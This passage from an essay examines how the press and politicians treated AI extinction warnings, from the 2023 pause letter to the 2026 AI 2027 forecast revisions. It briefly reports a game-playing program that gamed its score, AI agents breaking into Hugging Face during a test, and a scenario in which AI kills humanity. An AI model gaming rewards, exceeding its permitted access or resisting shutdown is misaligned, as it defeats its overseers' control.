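The essay came up at the White House the next day. The White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023) records that Peter Doocy of Fox News first asked about the pause letter and whether the administration would regulate AI. Jean-Pierre pointed to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the administration had published the previous October, and said it was working on a common approach across the government.

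Doocy then said an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was predicting that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die". He asked, "Would you agree that does not sound good?" The transcript records laughter, and Jean-Pierre also laughed and remarked on his delivery. Doocy continued, "It sounds crazy. But is it?" Jean-Pierre said "comprehensive process" five times over the whole exchange, told him the administration was taking the matter "very seriously", and finally thanked him "for the drama".

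People in the room may have been laughing at Doocy's wording rather than the prediction, and the transcript fits that explanation at least as well. He had followed an announcement of the end of the world with a deliberate understatement, and Jean-Pierre's first comment was about how he had put it. Doocy also left out Yudkowsky's condition that somebody first builds a superhumanly smart AI. He then asked whether President Biden worried that AI could become self-aware. In the essay, Yudkowsky had treated self-awareness mainly as a separate moral problem and had written that the danger didn't depend on it. Nobody asked about the proposed ban or the air strikes.

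Much of the coverage was about the joke. Mediaite's *Fox’s Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room* referred to a "robot apocalypse" and misdated the briefing. The Independent's *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means …* (Asher, 2023) led with the press secretary's reaction. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* was more informative because it quoted Yudkowsky's prediction with the condition that Doocy had omitted.

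Some people who shared Yudkowsky's fears were dismayed. A forum user compared the clip to *Don't Look Up*, a film in which politicians and television presenters make light of an approaching comet. Another user showed the essay to four friends with no connection to AI or effective altruism. One didn't understand why an AI would want to kill everyone but still favoured slowing down, because experts took the possibility seriously. A second agreed that safeguards were needed but found the essay overwrought and thought its argument was missing steps. Four friends are too few to represent Time's readers, but their reactions show that a reader could find the essay both exaggerated and worrying.

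### Twenty-two words on extinction

At the end of May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories wanted reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority, alongside other large dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hinton, Bengio and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all signed it.

Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023) explains that the extinction statement was so short because its signatories didn't necessarily agree on what the threat would look like or how to stop it. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, told the New York Times that he hadn't wanted a menu of 30 possible measures, because that "dilutes the message". He may also have learned from the pause letter, whose critics had objected to its footnotes, funding and six-month limit.

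Because the statement was so short, a signature showed that the person took extinction seriously but, as in 2015, not how likely they thought it was. It also did not show whether they wanted a pause, a regulator or only more research. The statement did not explain how AI might kill everyone, so readers had to imagine it, and the magazine's own interviewer apologised for thinking of Skynet.

The signatories were comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war as priorities. They didn't claim that AI was as likely to kill people as a nuclear war, or that it would do so in a similar way. Others had already made stronger comparisons with nuclear weapons. In March the technology critic Tristan Harris told an audience that AI is to everything else "what nukes are to the physical world". In May Newsweek published an article headlined "AI Is the Nuclear Bomb of the 21st Century", co-written by the chief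 executive of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

Former members of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, founded the Bulletin in 1945. It sets the Doomsday Clock, a yearly estimate of how close humanity is to destroying itself. Earlier in 2023 it had moved the clock to ninety seconds to midnight, largely because of the war in Ukraine. Its cautious report on the statement mentioned the problems that AI was already causing, and quoted Bender's joke that when "AI bros" point to a monster, people should behave like Scooby-Doo and pull off their mask. The Bulletin's editor, John Mecklin, told Columbia Journalism Review that experts disagreed about whether superintelligence would ever exist and, if so, when.

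That disagreement is the main weakness of the comparison. Vice had pointed out in March that nuclear weapons exist and people have seen what they do, whereas the AI that Yudkowsky feared might never arrive. A government can reasonably prepare for a danger that has never occurred, but it has less evidence for deciding how much to spend.

### Hinton leaves Google, and Time's cover

Hinton had left Google at the beginning of May so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. His departure gave the warnings more standing, though he presented no new experiment. Popular Science had complained in 2015 that reporters kept quoting outsiders, but that complaint didn't apply to him. Critics also couldn't easily accuse him of advertising Google's products, since he no longer worked there. In July Fortune (2023) counted Hinton and Bengio, two of the three "godfathers" of AI, among those who feared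 it could be humanity's downfall. LeCun, the third, didn't share that fear.

Time's June cover amplified the warning more crudely. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, also by Weiss-Blatt, describes the words "THE END OF HUMANITY" with the letters A and I highlighted. The phrase contains no condition, date or probability, and many more people would see it on a news-stand than would read the signatories' carefully limited sentence. Freethink puts it beside a headline about "Evil Superhuman AI Robots" rising up like the Terminator. The headline was worse than the cover, which at least exaggerated a claim that serious researchers had made. They hadn't mentioned the malice and bodies that the headline gave the machines.

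### The charge of panic

Weiss-Blatt had made her first attack in Techdirt in April, writing, "Instead of out-of-control AI, we have out-of-control panic." She found it funny when a British tabloid warned of a "psycho chatbot", but was alarmed that the New York Times and Time were now publishing similar fears.

She suspected that Altman's warnings were a sales pitch, since a machine that could end the world must be impressive. She compared them with the alarm over disinformation on Facebook, which had made the company's advertising look irresistibly persuasive. She argued that people like Yudkowsky and Harris made their living by selling fear.

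The sales-pitch claim is plausible for a company that wants investors, but it can't explain why Yudkowsky asked governments to close that company's computing clusters. Her second explanation covers his case, though a person can earn a living from a true warning. She also partly assumed that doomers are wrong, because her list of a "doomer's" traits included inventing fake scenarios, having no evidence and consuming too much science fiction.

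Her criticism of how reporters covered funding was stronger. In Freethink she complained that they seldom mentioned the rationalists and effective altruists who developed and promoted the warnings, or the rich donors behind them: Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, who was later convicted of fraud. She wanted reporters to ask who is giving a warning, which ideas shaped it and who pays for the work. These are ordinary questions about any campaign, and the answers help readers judge whether several organisations reached a conclusion independently or share the same backers, though they don't show whether the conclusion is correct.

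Her own accounts show how hard it is to report the funding accurately. She wrote in Techdirt that a $10 million gift from Musk "launched" the Future of Life Institute in 2015, although the institute had just held its Puerto Rico conference. She also named the Musk Foundation as by far the biggest donor in 2021, giving 3.5 million of 4 million euros. But she wrote in Freethink that the institute received more than half a billion dollars in cryptocurrency that year, which would make Musk's contribution tiny by comparison. Her questions apply to critics too. In Techdirt, she quoted two people from Meta, LeCun and Spencer Ante, against the warnings, and identified their employer without discussing its interest in avoiding a pause.

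Freethink also offers a simpler explanation for the coverage: frightening stories attract readers. A Guardian writer reported that his article on the worst outcomes of AI had five times as many readers as its companion on the best ones. An essay about "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the Financial Times website the day it appeared. These two examples don't measure the press as a whole, but they suggest that editors had a reason to publish such stories whatever the donors wanted.

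Columbia Journalism Review defended the coverage, arguing that experts were seriously debating whether AI threatened humanity's existence, which made the question existential whoever turned out to be right. Mecklin was more restrained, saying the Bulletin had always published conflicting views. He thought the warnings would be useful if they led governments to take AI's dangers seriously. Ryan Heath, then a reporter at Axios, told Weiss-Blatt that congratulating a company on great AI does not hold anyone to account.

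These replies justify reporting on the dispute, but they don't support a magazine cover that announces the end of humanity. A reporter who writes that experts disagree should also explain what they disagree about, how many take each side and who employs them. Weiss-Blatt wasn't asking reporters to ignore the warnings, so her demand for context is compatible with the editors' case.

### From the summer to November

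Politicians responded quickly. Altman appeared before Congress in May and pleaded with lawmakers to regulate the technology his company was making, and that month the White House invited the heads of the leading AI companies to a meeting. In the autumn Biden issued an executive order placing some restraints on AI development, and Britain held an international summit on AI safety. The three documents probably added urgency to these events, but they weren't the only cause. ChatGPT had impressed politicians too, and the process that Jean-Pierre kept mentioning had begun before the pause letter.

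The pause that the letter called for did not happen. The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* concluded that the letter had made headlines and started a debate but had no effect on the industry's pace. The institute had said its real hope was that companies would use the time to coordinate, and that the work would take longer than six months.

By early November the press was also reporting a backlash. TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* conceded that people who feared extinction might have reached their conclusions in good faith, but argued that others with different intentions were exploiting them. It reported that several prominent researchers, provoked by Biden's order, had "finally started pushing back hard". Investors soon ridiculed the signatories as well.

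The word "finally" is unfair to the earlier critics. Gebru, Bender and Mitchell had objected within days of the pause letter, and by April LeCun was comparing fear of AI to an apocalyptic religion. In July Fortune had reported that a group of experts rejected the nightmare of "evil robot overlords" but still wanted strong regulation. Their position was hard to fit into a story about doomers and their opponents.

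## Ridicule from investors and politicians, 2023 to 2026

A week after the extinction statement, the investor Marc Andreessen published an essay of about 7,000 words, "Why AI Will Save the World", on the website of a16z, the venture capital firm he co-founded. He said on a podcast that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington, as Shin (2023) reported in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*. Two other investors made similar attacks in 2025: David Sacks, then an adviser to President Trump on AI, and Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the surveillance company Palantir. All three combined real arguments with insults, often within a few lines of each other.

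### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen thought the push for AI regulation was a case of what economists call "Baptists and bootleggers", in which sincere reformers give cover to people who profit from the new rules. The term refers to Prohibition in the 1920s, when American Baptists supported the ban on alcohol for moral reasons and bootleggers grew rich by selling it illegally. Andreessen called the Baptists "naive ideologues" and the bootleggers "cynical operators", and wrote that the bootleggers usually get what they want, protection from competitors. His example was the banking reform of 2010. Reformers had wanted to break up the "too big to fail" banks, but those banks later grew much larger.

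As Andreessen acknowledged, the argument works even if the reformers are honest and the danger is real. It is a good reason to check who would benefit from a proposed rule. But it isn't evidence about whether AI is dangerous, and a single example from banking doesn't show how often reform ends this way.

Andreessen then stretched the term "bootlegger", someone who profits from the ban itself, to include anyone who receives a salary or grant "to foster AI panic". He wrote that AI safety experts "are paid to be doomers, and their statements should be processed appropriately". By that standard readers should discount his own statements too, because his firm invests in AI companies. He ended the essay by saying he and his firm were "thrilled to back" the engineers building AI, but didn't discuss this as a conflict of interest.

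He admitted that questioning people's motives isn't enough, and offered two objections to the fear itself. One was that it rests on a "category error". He argued that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control. Because evolution never prepared it to fight for survival, he said, it has no goals and will no more come alive than a toaster.

Bostrom's argument applies to any machine that chooses actions because they advance some goal, whether or not the machine is alive. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives an example in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025). In 2016 he and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, described a program that had learned to play a boat-racing game. Instead of finishing the race, it kept scoring points by circling through the same target, hitting walls and setting itself on fire. The program wasn't alive, but it pursued a high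 score in a way its makers hadn't intended. Its behavior was far from a threat to humanity, but it shows that knowing a machine isn't alive doesn't settle whether it could be dangerous.

Andreessen's other objection was that the prediction can't be tested. He asked what observation would prove it wrong and how anyone would know that a dangerous point was near. Heidy Khlaaf makes the same complaint. This is the stronger of his two objections, since anyone who predicts extinction ought to be able to name evidence that would change their mind. Andreessen, however, treated the lack of good answers as a reason to question the believers' motives, which he said he "would normally not do".

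### The charge that AI risk is a cult

Andreessen wrote that "AI risk" had "developed into a cult", and mentioned the Peoples Temple and the Manson Family, two Californian groups known for mass death and murder. He cited as evidence the believers' extreme proposals and their rich donors, who had included Sam Bankman-Fried. He also copied Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, the belief that a coming event will transform society, and inserted phrases about AI in brackets.

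One of the insertions was "nuclear strikes on unregulated AI". Yudkowsky had proposed air strikes, but not nuclear ones. The bracket method would also work on Andreessen, who called the development of AI "a moral obligation" and thought that machines able to do all human work would lead to "a material utopia". He presented no evidence of the usual signs of a cult, such as a leader who controls the members' lives or cuts them off from their families. The Zizians later gave the charge some support, but only for one small group. Even a real cult could be right about a danger, so the charge doesn't refute the argument.

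He also got a basic term wrong. He described "AI alignment" as a term used by people worried about hate speech and misinformation, and then asked whose values the machines would follow. That is a fair question about what a chatbot may say, but researchers who fear losing control of AI use "alignment" for a different problem, such as a machine that resists being switched off, which would be a problem for people of any political views.

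A Wall Street Journal column, which To Vima reprinted, joked that the paperclip maximizer was coming true, but with predictions of AI doom filling the world instead of paperclips. The columnist argued that people would test AI repeatedly on harmless tasks before trusting it with dangerous ones, as engineers do with switches for nuclear power plants. Careful engineers do work this way, but the argument assumes that the tests are safe, and in 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

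### A list of enemies

Andreessen followed the essay with "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" on 16 October 2023. Its best argument about AI is that delay leads to deaths, because AI could prevent many common causes of death, from car crashes to pandemics. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) judged that this would have been a powerful case if he had stopped there. But he went further and described holding back AI as "a form of murder", according to 404 Media.

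Andreessen's argument depends on how much a delay would reduce the chance of extinction. About 55 million people die each year. Even if AI could prevent all of those deaths, which is far more than he claimed, a one-year delay would save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points (55 million ÷ 8 billion). The argument is therefore strong for someone who thinks the risk is close to zero or that a delay wouldn't reduce it. Andreessen had dismissed the risk as superstition in June, so he had no need to weigh it against the deaths a delay would cause.

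The manifesto also contains a list of enemies. "Our enemies are not bad people—but rather bad ideas," Andreessen wrote. He described a sixty-year "mass demoralization campaign" and put "existential risk" first among its names, which also included sustainability, tech ethics and risk management. Grouping them spared him from answering each one separately. But Fortune (2023) quotes another entry that names "the know-it-all credentialed expert" as an enemy, and found both of his essays "largely concerned with bashing" ideological opponents.

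The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus ridiculed Andreessen in turn. In *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto?*, he compared Andreessen to Richard Nixon and said that he had cited 56 allies and nobody who disagreed. Marcus also claimed that Andreessen had declared anyone who disagreed with him an enemy, but left out the manifesto's sentence about bad ideas. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had interviewed Andreessen that year, published detailed counterarguments. Andreessen blocked him on Twitter, according to the encyclopedia article *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*.

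### Who pays the advisers

In October 2023 Politico provided firmer evidence about money than Andreessen had. It reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit, was paying the salaries of AI advisers in congressional offices and federal agencies. Much of Horizon's money came from Open Philanthropy, the foundation through which Dustin Moskovitz supported many effective altruist causes. Moskovitz had also invested in Anthropic, so he stood to gain if new rules favoured it.

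Critics of such funding sometimes call it astroturf, meaning a campaign funded by rich donors but presented as a popular movement. The word doesn't suit advisers in government offices, who make no such claim. A more serious concern is that lawmakers who know little about AI may hear mainly from people selected by one donor's programme. The main objection to the reporting is that outside organisations have paid for fellows in Congress for decades. In December Politico itself reported that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies were helping to fund AI fellows in Senate offices.

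In August 2025 Andreessen's firm helped launch and fund Leading the Future, a network of political committees that began with more than $100 million and opposed candidates who wanted strict state laws on AI.

### Sacks and the charge of capture

Clark's essay, published on 13 October 2025, began as a speech at a conference in Berkeley. He compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds only clothes on a chair, but in 2025, Clark wrote, the light reveals "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". By the next day Sacks had accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Regulatory capture means getting the rules to serve a company's own interests. Sacks also held Anthropic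 "principally responsible" for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups.

A suspicious reader can find some support for the accusation in the essay. Clark called himself "deeply afraid", predicted that "there will surely be some crisis", and wanted policy ideas ready for it. He noted that a crisis gives politicians "air cover" for bolder measures. But the measures he asked for were mild. He wanted the public to force AI companies, including his own, to share data on jobs, users' mental health and misaligned systems. He didn't ask for licences or government approval of new models. He also questioned his opponents' motives, claiming some people were "spending tremendous amounts of money" to persuade the public that AI is only a tool.

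Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei (2025) answered more fully in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. Anthropic had supported SB 53, a Californian law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols. The law exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and Amodei said Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. He added that hurting start-ups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers.

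The exemption is good evidence that Anthropic didn't support this law to crush small competitors. It is weaker evidence against regulatory capture in general, because a law for large companies can still favour whichever is best prepared, and later rules may cover more companies. Sacks's claim about the states was also exaggerated. Earlier in 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Anthropic had opposed the ban, but so had many other organisations, so its opposition alone is unlikely to explain the vote.

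Anthropic's defenders included Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, whose support Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, drew on years of covering companies to conclude that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". If he is right, the charge of "fear-mongering" is unfair, but that doesn't answer Andreessen's version of the capture argument, which allows for sincere believers. An honest company can still profit from the rules it wants. Albergotti also quoted Liron Shapira, a commentator who fears AI and likewise thinks Anthropic's staff are sincere, but who complained that a safety-minded company building AI "makes it okay for anybody to build AI".

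Sacks had interests of his own, as a venture capitalist and as a White House official defending start-ups and the administration's policy. Those interests don't make him wrong about regulatory capture, but they are the same kind he found suspicious in Anthropic.

### "A DMV for AI"

The quarrel resumed in August 2026, after Sacks had left his White House post. The investor Gavin Baker said on *All-In*, the podcast Sacks co-hosts, that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense". *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reports both this denial and Sacks's reply that Amodei himself hadn't addressed the quotation. Whether or not Amodei denies it, the remark is poor evidence of a plan to control the economy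 because it is second-hand and its sources are anonymous.

Sacks's joke about a "DMV for AI" referred to the Department of Motor Vehicles, where Americans queue for driving licences. He argued that models would wait in "long queues" for testing while China, without such rules, caught up. Sacks also objected to concentrated power, writing that his own side thought advanced AI "too powerful to centralize", while Amodei thought it "too powerful to distribute". Amodei agreed that AI tends to concentrate economic power, because training and running it takes so much computing, but said he tried to propose rules that slowed the largest companies and gave smaller ones an advantage.

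Kahn sided with Amodei. He pointed out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, and that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content. The restaurant example shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but it isn't evidence of how long a government would need to test an advanced AI model, which was the issue in Sacks's point about a queue.

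Baker also blamed Amodei's warnings for the public's dislike of AI. Amodei replied that the cause was "a crisis of trust", and that the fairest criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they hadn't yet delivered the benefits they promised. Neither offered evidence of what had changed people's minds.

### Thiel's Antichrist

In September and October 2025, Thiel gave four lectures to paying audiences in San Francisco on the Antichrist, the false saviour whom some Christians expect before the end of the world. Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is ‘Someone Like’ This AI Doomer* recounts that on 15 September he said the Antichrist of this century would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science" and added, "It's someone like Greta or Eliezer", meaning the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky. In the second lecture he called those two and Bostrom "legionnaires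 of the Antichrist" who "argue for world government to stop science", according to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025).

This misdescribes both AI thinkers. Yudkowsky wants a treaty to stop the race to build superintelligence, which is a small part of science, and Bostrom's 2003 paper favoured building it. Thiel also knew Yudkowsky's work well. He began funding Yudkowsky's institute in 2005, and Gizmodo joked that Thiel would have himself to blame if Yudkowsky turned out to be the Antichrist.

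Thiel's theology contains an argument that doesn't depend on the Bible. A government strong enough to stop dangerous technology everywhere might become a tyranny that nobody could escape, and fear of catastrophe would help it gain power. Thiel found this argument in a biblical warning about people who promise "peace and safety". Andreessen had made a secular version of it in 2023, when he asked whether banning AI would take a world government that monitored every computer. The argument is a serious objection to the worldwide ban that Yudkowsky proposed, but it applies much less to a law like SB 53.

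Fortune's *Peter Thiel is delivering 4 private sold-out lectures at a club* (2025) noted beforehand that the organisers had declared the lectures off the record. The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel says Antichrist ‘Wants a Nobel Peace Prize’*, whose writer obtained transcripts, reports that Reuters, The Guardian and The Washington Post did too. The secrecy probably enlarged the audience, as LessWrong's ban had done for the basilisk, but Thiel seems to have expected this. *Tech billionaire Thiel claims regulators are the 'antichrist'* (Clarke, 2025) quotes him calling the secrecy "a pretty good marketing shtick if you want everybody to hear about something".

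Clarke's headline went further than Thiel had. Thiel had called his opponents types or servants of the Antichrist, but Reason noted that he never said who the Antichrist was. Otherwise, outlets differed more in tone than in facts. Reason described the lectures as "surprisingly libertarian" and took Thiel's worries about financial surveillance seriously, while Gizmodo wrote of his "bizarre new proselytizing" and the "coming Dark Lord". Many critics accused Thiel of the apocalyptic thinking he saw in others. The UnPopulist's *Peter Thiel Looks Everywhere for the Antichrist Except the Mirror* argued that the technology he funds could serve an oppressive state, and described protesters outside the hall with signs reading "HAIL THIEL". In October 2026, Relevant's *Peter Thiel Has Spent Three Years Lecturing on the Antichrist* summarised a calmer assessment by David Gibson of Fordham University,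 who found "a fairly standard-issue American evangelical worldview" beneath the learned references.

Thiel's wealth and reputation, which Yudkowsky had largely lacked for years, also won him a patient hearing. In *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, his friend and fellow investor Joe Lonsdale conceded that readers could be forgiven for looking away if "a random person" had taken up the subject.

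*Peter Thiel brings his Antichrist lectures to Rome* (Bove, 2026) reports that Italian politicians called Thiel's ideas "scandalous" when he took the lectures there in March 2026. By July he had also set out the theory in two essays for the religious magazine *First Things*. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet at his ‘Antichrist’ theory*, explains that in Thiel's account the legionnaires serve the Antichrist without knowing it, which makes them naive instead of wicked. Lichtenberg also observes that this Antichrist closely resembles the people who want to regulate Thiel's companies. Thiel may still be sincere, and his fear of a world state isn't unreasonable just because it suits his investments. But safety researchers accused of unknowingly serving the Antichrist can't answer the charge by proposing a narrower law, as they could if they were accused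 of wanting too much government. Even a modest safety proposal would count as more evidence against them.

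## AI 2027 and If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies in the reviews

Two works took the case for AI catastrophe to a large audience in 2025. *AI 2027* appeared in April as a free website. It attaches a date to its story, and many reporters treated that date as a prophecy. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on 16 September, the day after Thiel had linked Yudkowsky with the Antichrist. The book gives no date, so its reviewers argued about the reasoning, the proposed remedy and the people who wrote it.

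### A scenario named after a year

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit that forecasts how AI will develop. His co-authors on *AI 2027* included the forecaster Eli Lifland and Scott Alexander, who had parodied press coverage of AI risk in 2014. Lifland said in the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they knew of no good scenario that tried to follow events all the way through.

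*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario in which AI agents take over coding and then AI research, each generation helps to build a more capable one, and a superintelligence exists by the end of 2027. The scenario has two endings. In the "race" ending, the AI kills everyone by mid-2030 to make room for solar panels and data centres. Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote that ending first, then added a "slowdown" ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. They called the scenario their best guess but also "one of many possible futures", and planned prizes for the best alternatives.

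AI 2027 is named after the year its forecasters thought most likely, or the mode. Their medians, the dates by which they gave AI a 50% chance of reaching a milestone, were later. In an invented example, a forecaster gives a milestone a 10% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the remaining 45% over later decades. The mode is 2027, but the median falls in 2029, when the total chance reaches 50%.

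The title still made a misreading likely. Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 when the team began drafting in January 2024, but it moved to 2028 before publication. Alexander acknowledged this in the subtitle of *Introducing AI 2027*, his announcement on Astral Codex Ten: "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to the project, did not expect AI to outperform the best company engineers until around 2032. But the team waited until 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication, to add a note to the website saying that 2027 was their mode and that their medians were later.

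Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks, by the authors' count. Vice President JD Vance was apparently among them. The Guardian, in an article reprinted as Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, wrote that he "appeared to reference" the scenario in a May 2025 interview about competition with China. Later coverage dropped the qualification. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*, a Romanian retelling of the Guardian's article, said that he had referred to the scenario, and Axios' *First look* (2026) stated that he had read it. His interest gave the scenario standing in Washington but added no evidence for it.

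Gary Marcus called the AI 2027 scenario a "work of fiction" and some of its conclusions "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo". Any detailed story about the future is fiction in that sense, so calling it fiction doesn't show which step is wrong. Malcolm Murray, an author of the *International AI Safety Report*, objected more specifically in the Guardian that AI would need many more practical skills for such a scenario, and that the "enormous inertia in the real world" would delay a complete change in society. This is a good reason to doubt how fast AI could transform armies and factories, but a weaker objection to the early steps of the story, which take place inside an AI company eager to automate its own work.

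### The postponed apocalypse

At the end of December 2025 the AI Futures Project published a new forecasting model with later dates. On 6 January the Guardian reported that a leading expert had delayed his timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity", and that the new forecast put superintelligence in 2034. Soon afterwards, eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) described a "Leading AI Doomsayer" rethinking "Humanity's End". In Bulgaria, Dnes.bg's *Унищожаването на човечеството от изкуствения интелект се отлага* announced that AI's destruction of humanity had been postponed.

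The worst version was *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), in the American business magazine Inc. It began by saying that Kokotajlo "predicted the end of the world would happen in April 2027". The article put the deaths three years earlier than the scenario does and left out the ending in which they don't happen. The Croatian outlet Bug made the same claim in its headline, *Predviđao je da će AI uništiti čovječanstvo do 2027* ("He predicted that AI would destroy humanity by 2027").

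The authors published a correction on 27 January. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists three kinds of error:

- The Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror had implied that the authors were confident about 2027.
- The Guardian, The Independent, The Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had compared the old mode with a newer figure based on medians, which exaggerated the change.
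- The same four had treated the forecast displayed on the project's website as Kokotajlo's view, although it used Lifland's settings.

The first complaint is slightly unfair to the Guardian, whose article said that 2027 was a "most likely" guess and that some of the team had longer timelines. The second and third matter more. A reader who saw 2027 replaced by 2034 would conclude that Kokotajlo had moved his forecast by seven years, but his median for artificial general intelligence (AGI) had moved by about two and a half years since April 2025. The project defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* quoted his estimate of "around 2030" and mentioned a delay of about three years, but also gave 2034 for superintelligence without explaining whose forecast it was.

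The authors called the comparison of modes with medians "wrong, but tricky" and accepted some of the blame, because they hadn't prominently displayed their old medians or their new mode. They had also e-mailed all the publications. Only one replied, and it denied that anything was wrong with its article.

### The forecasts come forward again

On 2 April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reversed direction and moved the forecasts earlier. It mainly covers the "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for AGI moved about a year and a half earlier, which gives the approximate figures in the last row of the table.

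| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

They had two main reasons. METR measures AI progress by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks a model can complete. Kokotajlo and Lifland had thought this length was doubling every five and a half months, and now thought it was doubling every four or four and a half. Kokotajlo was also impressed enough by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to lower his requirement for an Automated Coder. He had thought an Automated Coder would need to complete tasks that take a person three years, with 80% reliability, and now thought one year would be enough. In the discussion below the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, a reader asked whether the forecast really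 implied a 50% chance that by July 2029 an AI could design complex machinery as well as an expert engineer, and was told that it did.

The press paid much less attention to this than to the delay. Two small AI-news sites reported it. *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) gave both men's figures correctly. gentic.news' *AI-2027 Authors Accelerate AGI Timelines, Citing Rapid Progress in Agentic Coding*, which was marked as AI-generated, mistook "Daniel's Automated Coder (AC) median" for the name of the milestone. No national newspaper seems to have run a separate story on the change, although a search can easily miss one. In the same month, Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) still told business readers that the authors had pushed the likely arrival of AGI back to between 2029 and 2032.

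This imbalance is partly innocent, because the January shift was larger and came with a new model and website, while the April update was a short technical post. "Doomsayer changes his mind" is also an easier story to tell than a revised doubling time. Still, someone who followed the subject only through newspapers would have heard that the danger was receding, but not that the same forecasters had changed direction three months later. In October, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) still reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2027 to 2034 in January. Neither year had been his median at the time in question, and by October he had shortened his forecast twice, although the second change, in August, was slight (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

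A much bigger change came on 10 November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The AI Futures Project calculated that, if METR was right, the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. The project's own model had put the chance of so large an effect by that date at less than 4%. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all thought AI would probably be able to replace a company's human researchers at some point in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development. They put the chance of AGI before 2028 at 35–65%.

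Nine days later the trade publication Defense One ran an article by Croxton (2026), *‘I was seriously wrong’*, under the headline that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year", so the press doesn't ignore every shortened forecast. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who shares many of the authors' fears, put the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 below 50%. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, he also worried that some people were overreacting and treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. The authors' own headline, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", didn't help, because it left out the condition about a slowdown. In January they had complained that reporters made them sound too sure of the same year.

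Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to the end of 2030 and most of the way back within a year. Changing a date in response to evidence, in either direction, doesn't show that a forecaster made a false prediction. But after shifts this large, any single year he names, including the one in the latest update, deserves little weight.

### What Yudkowsky and Soares argue

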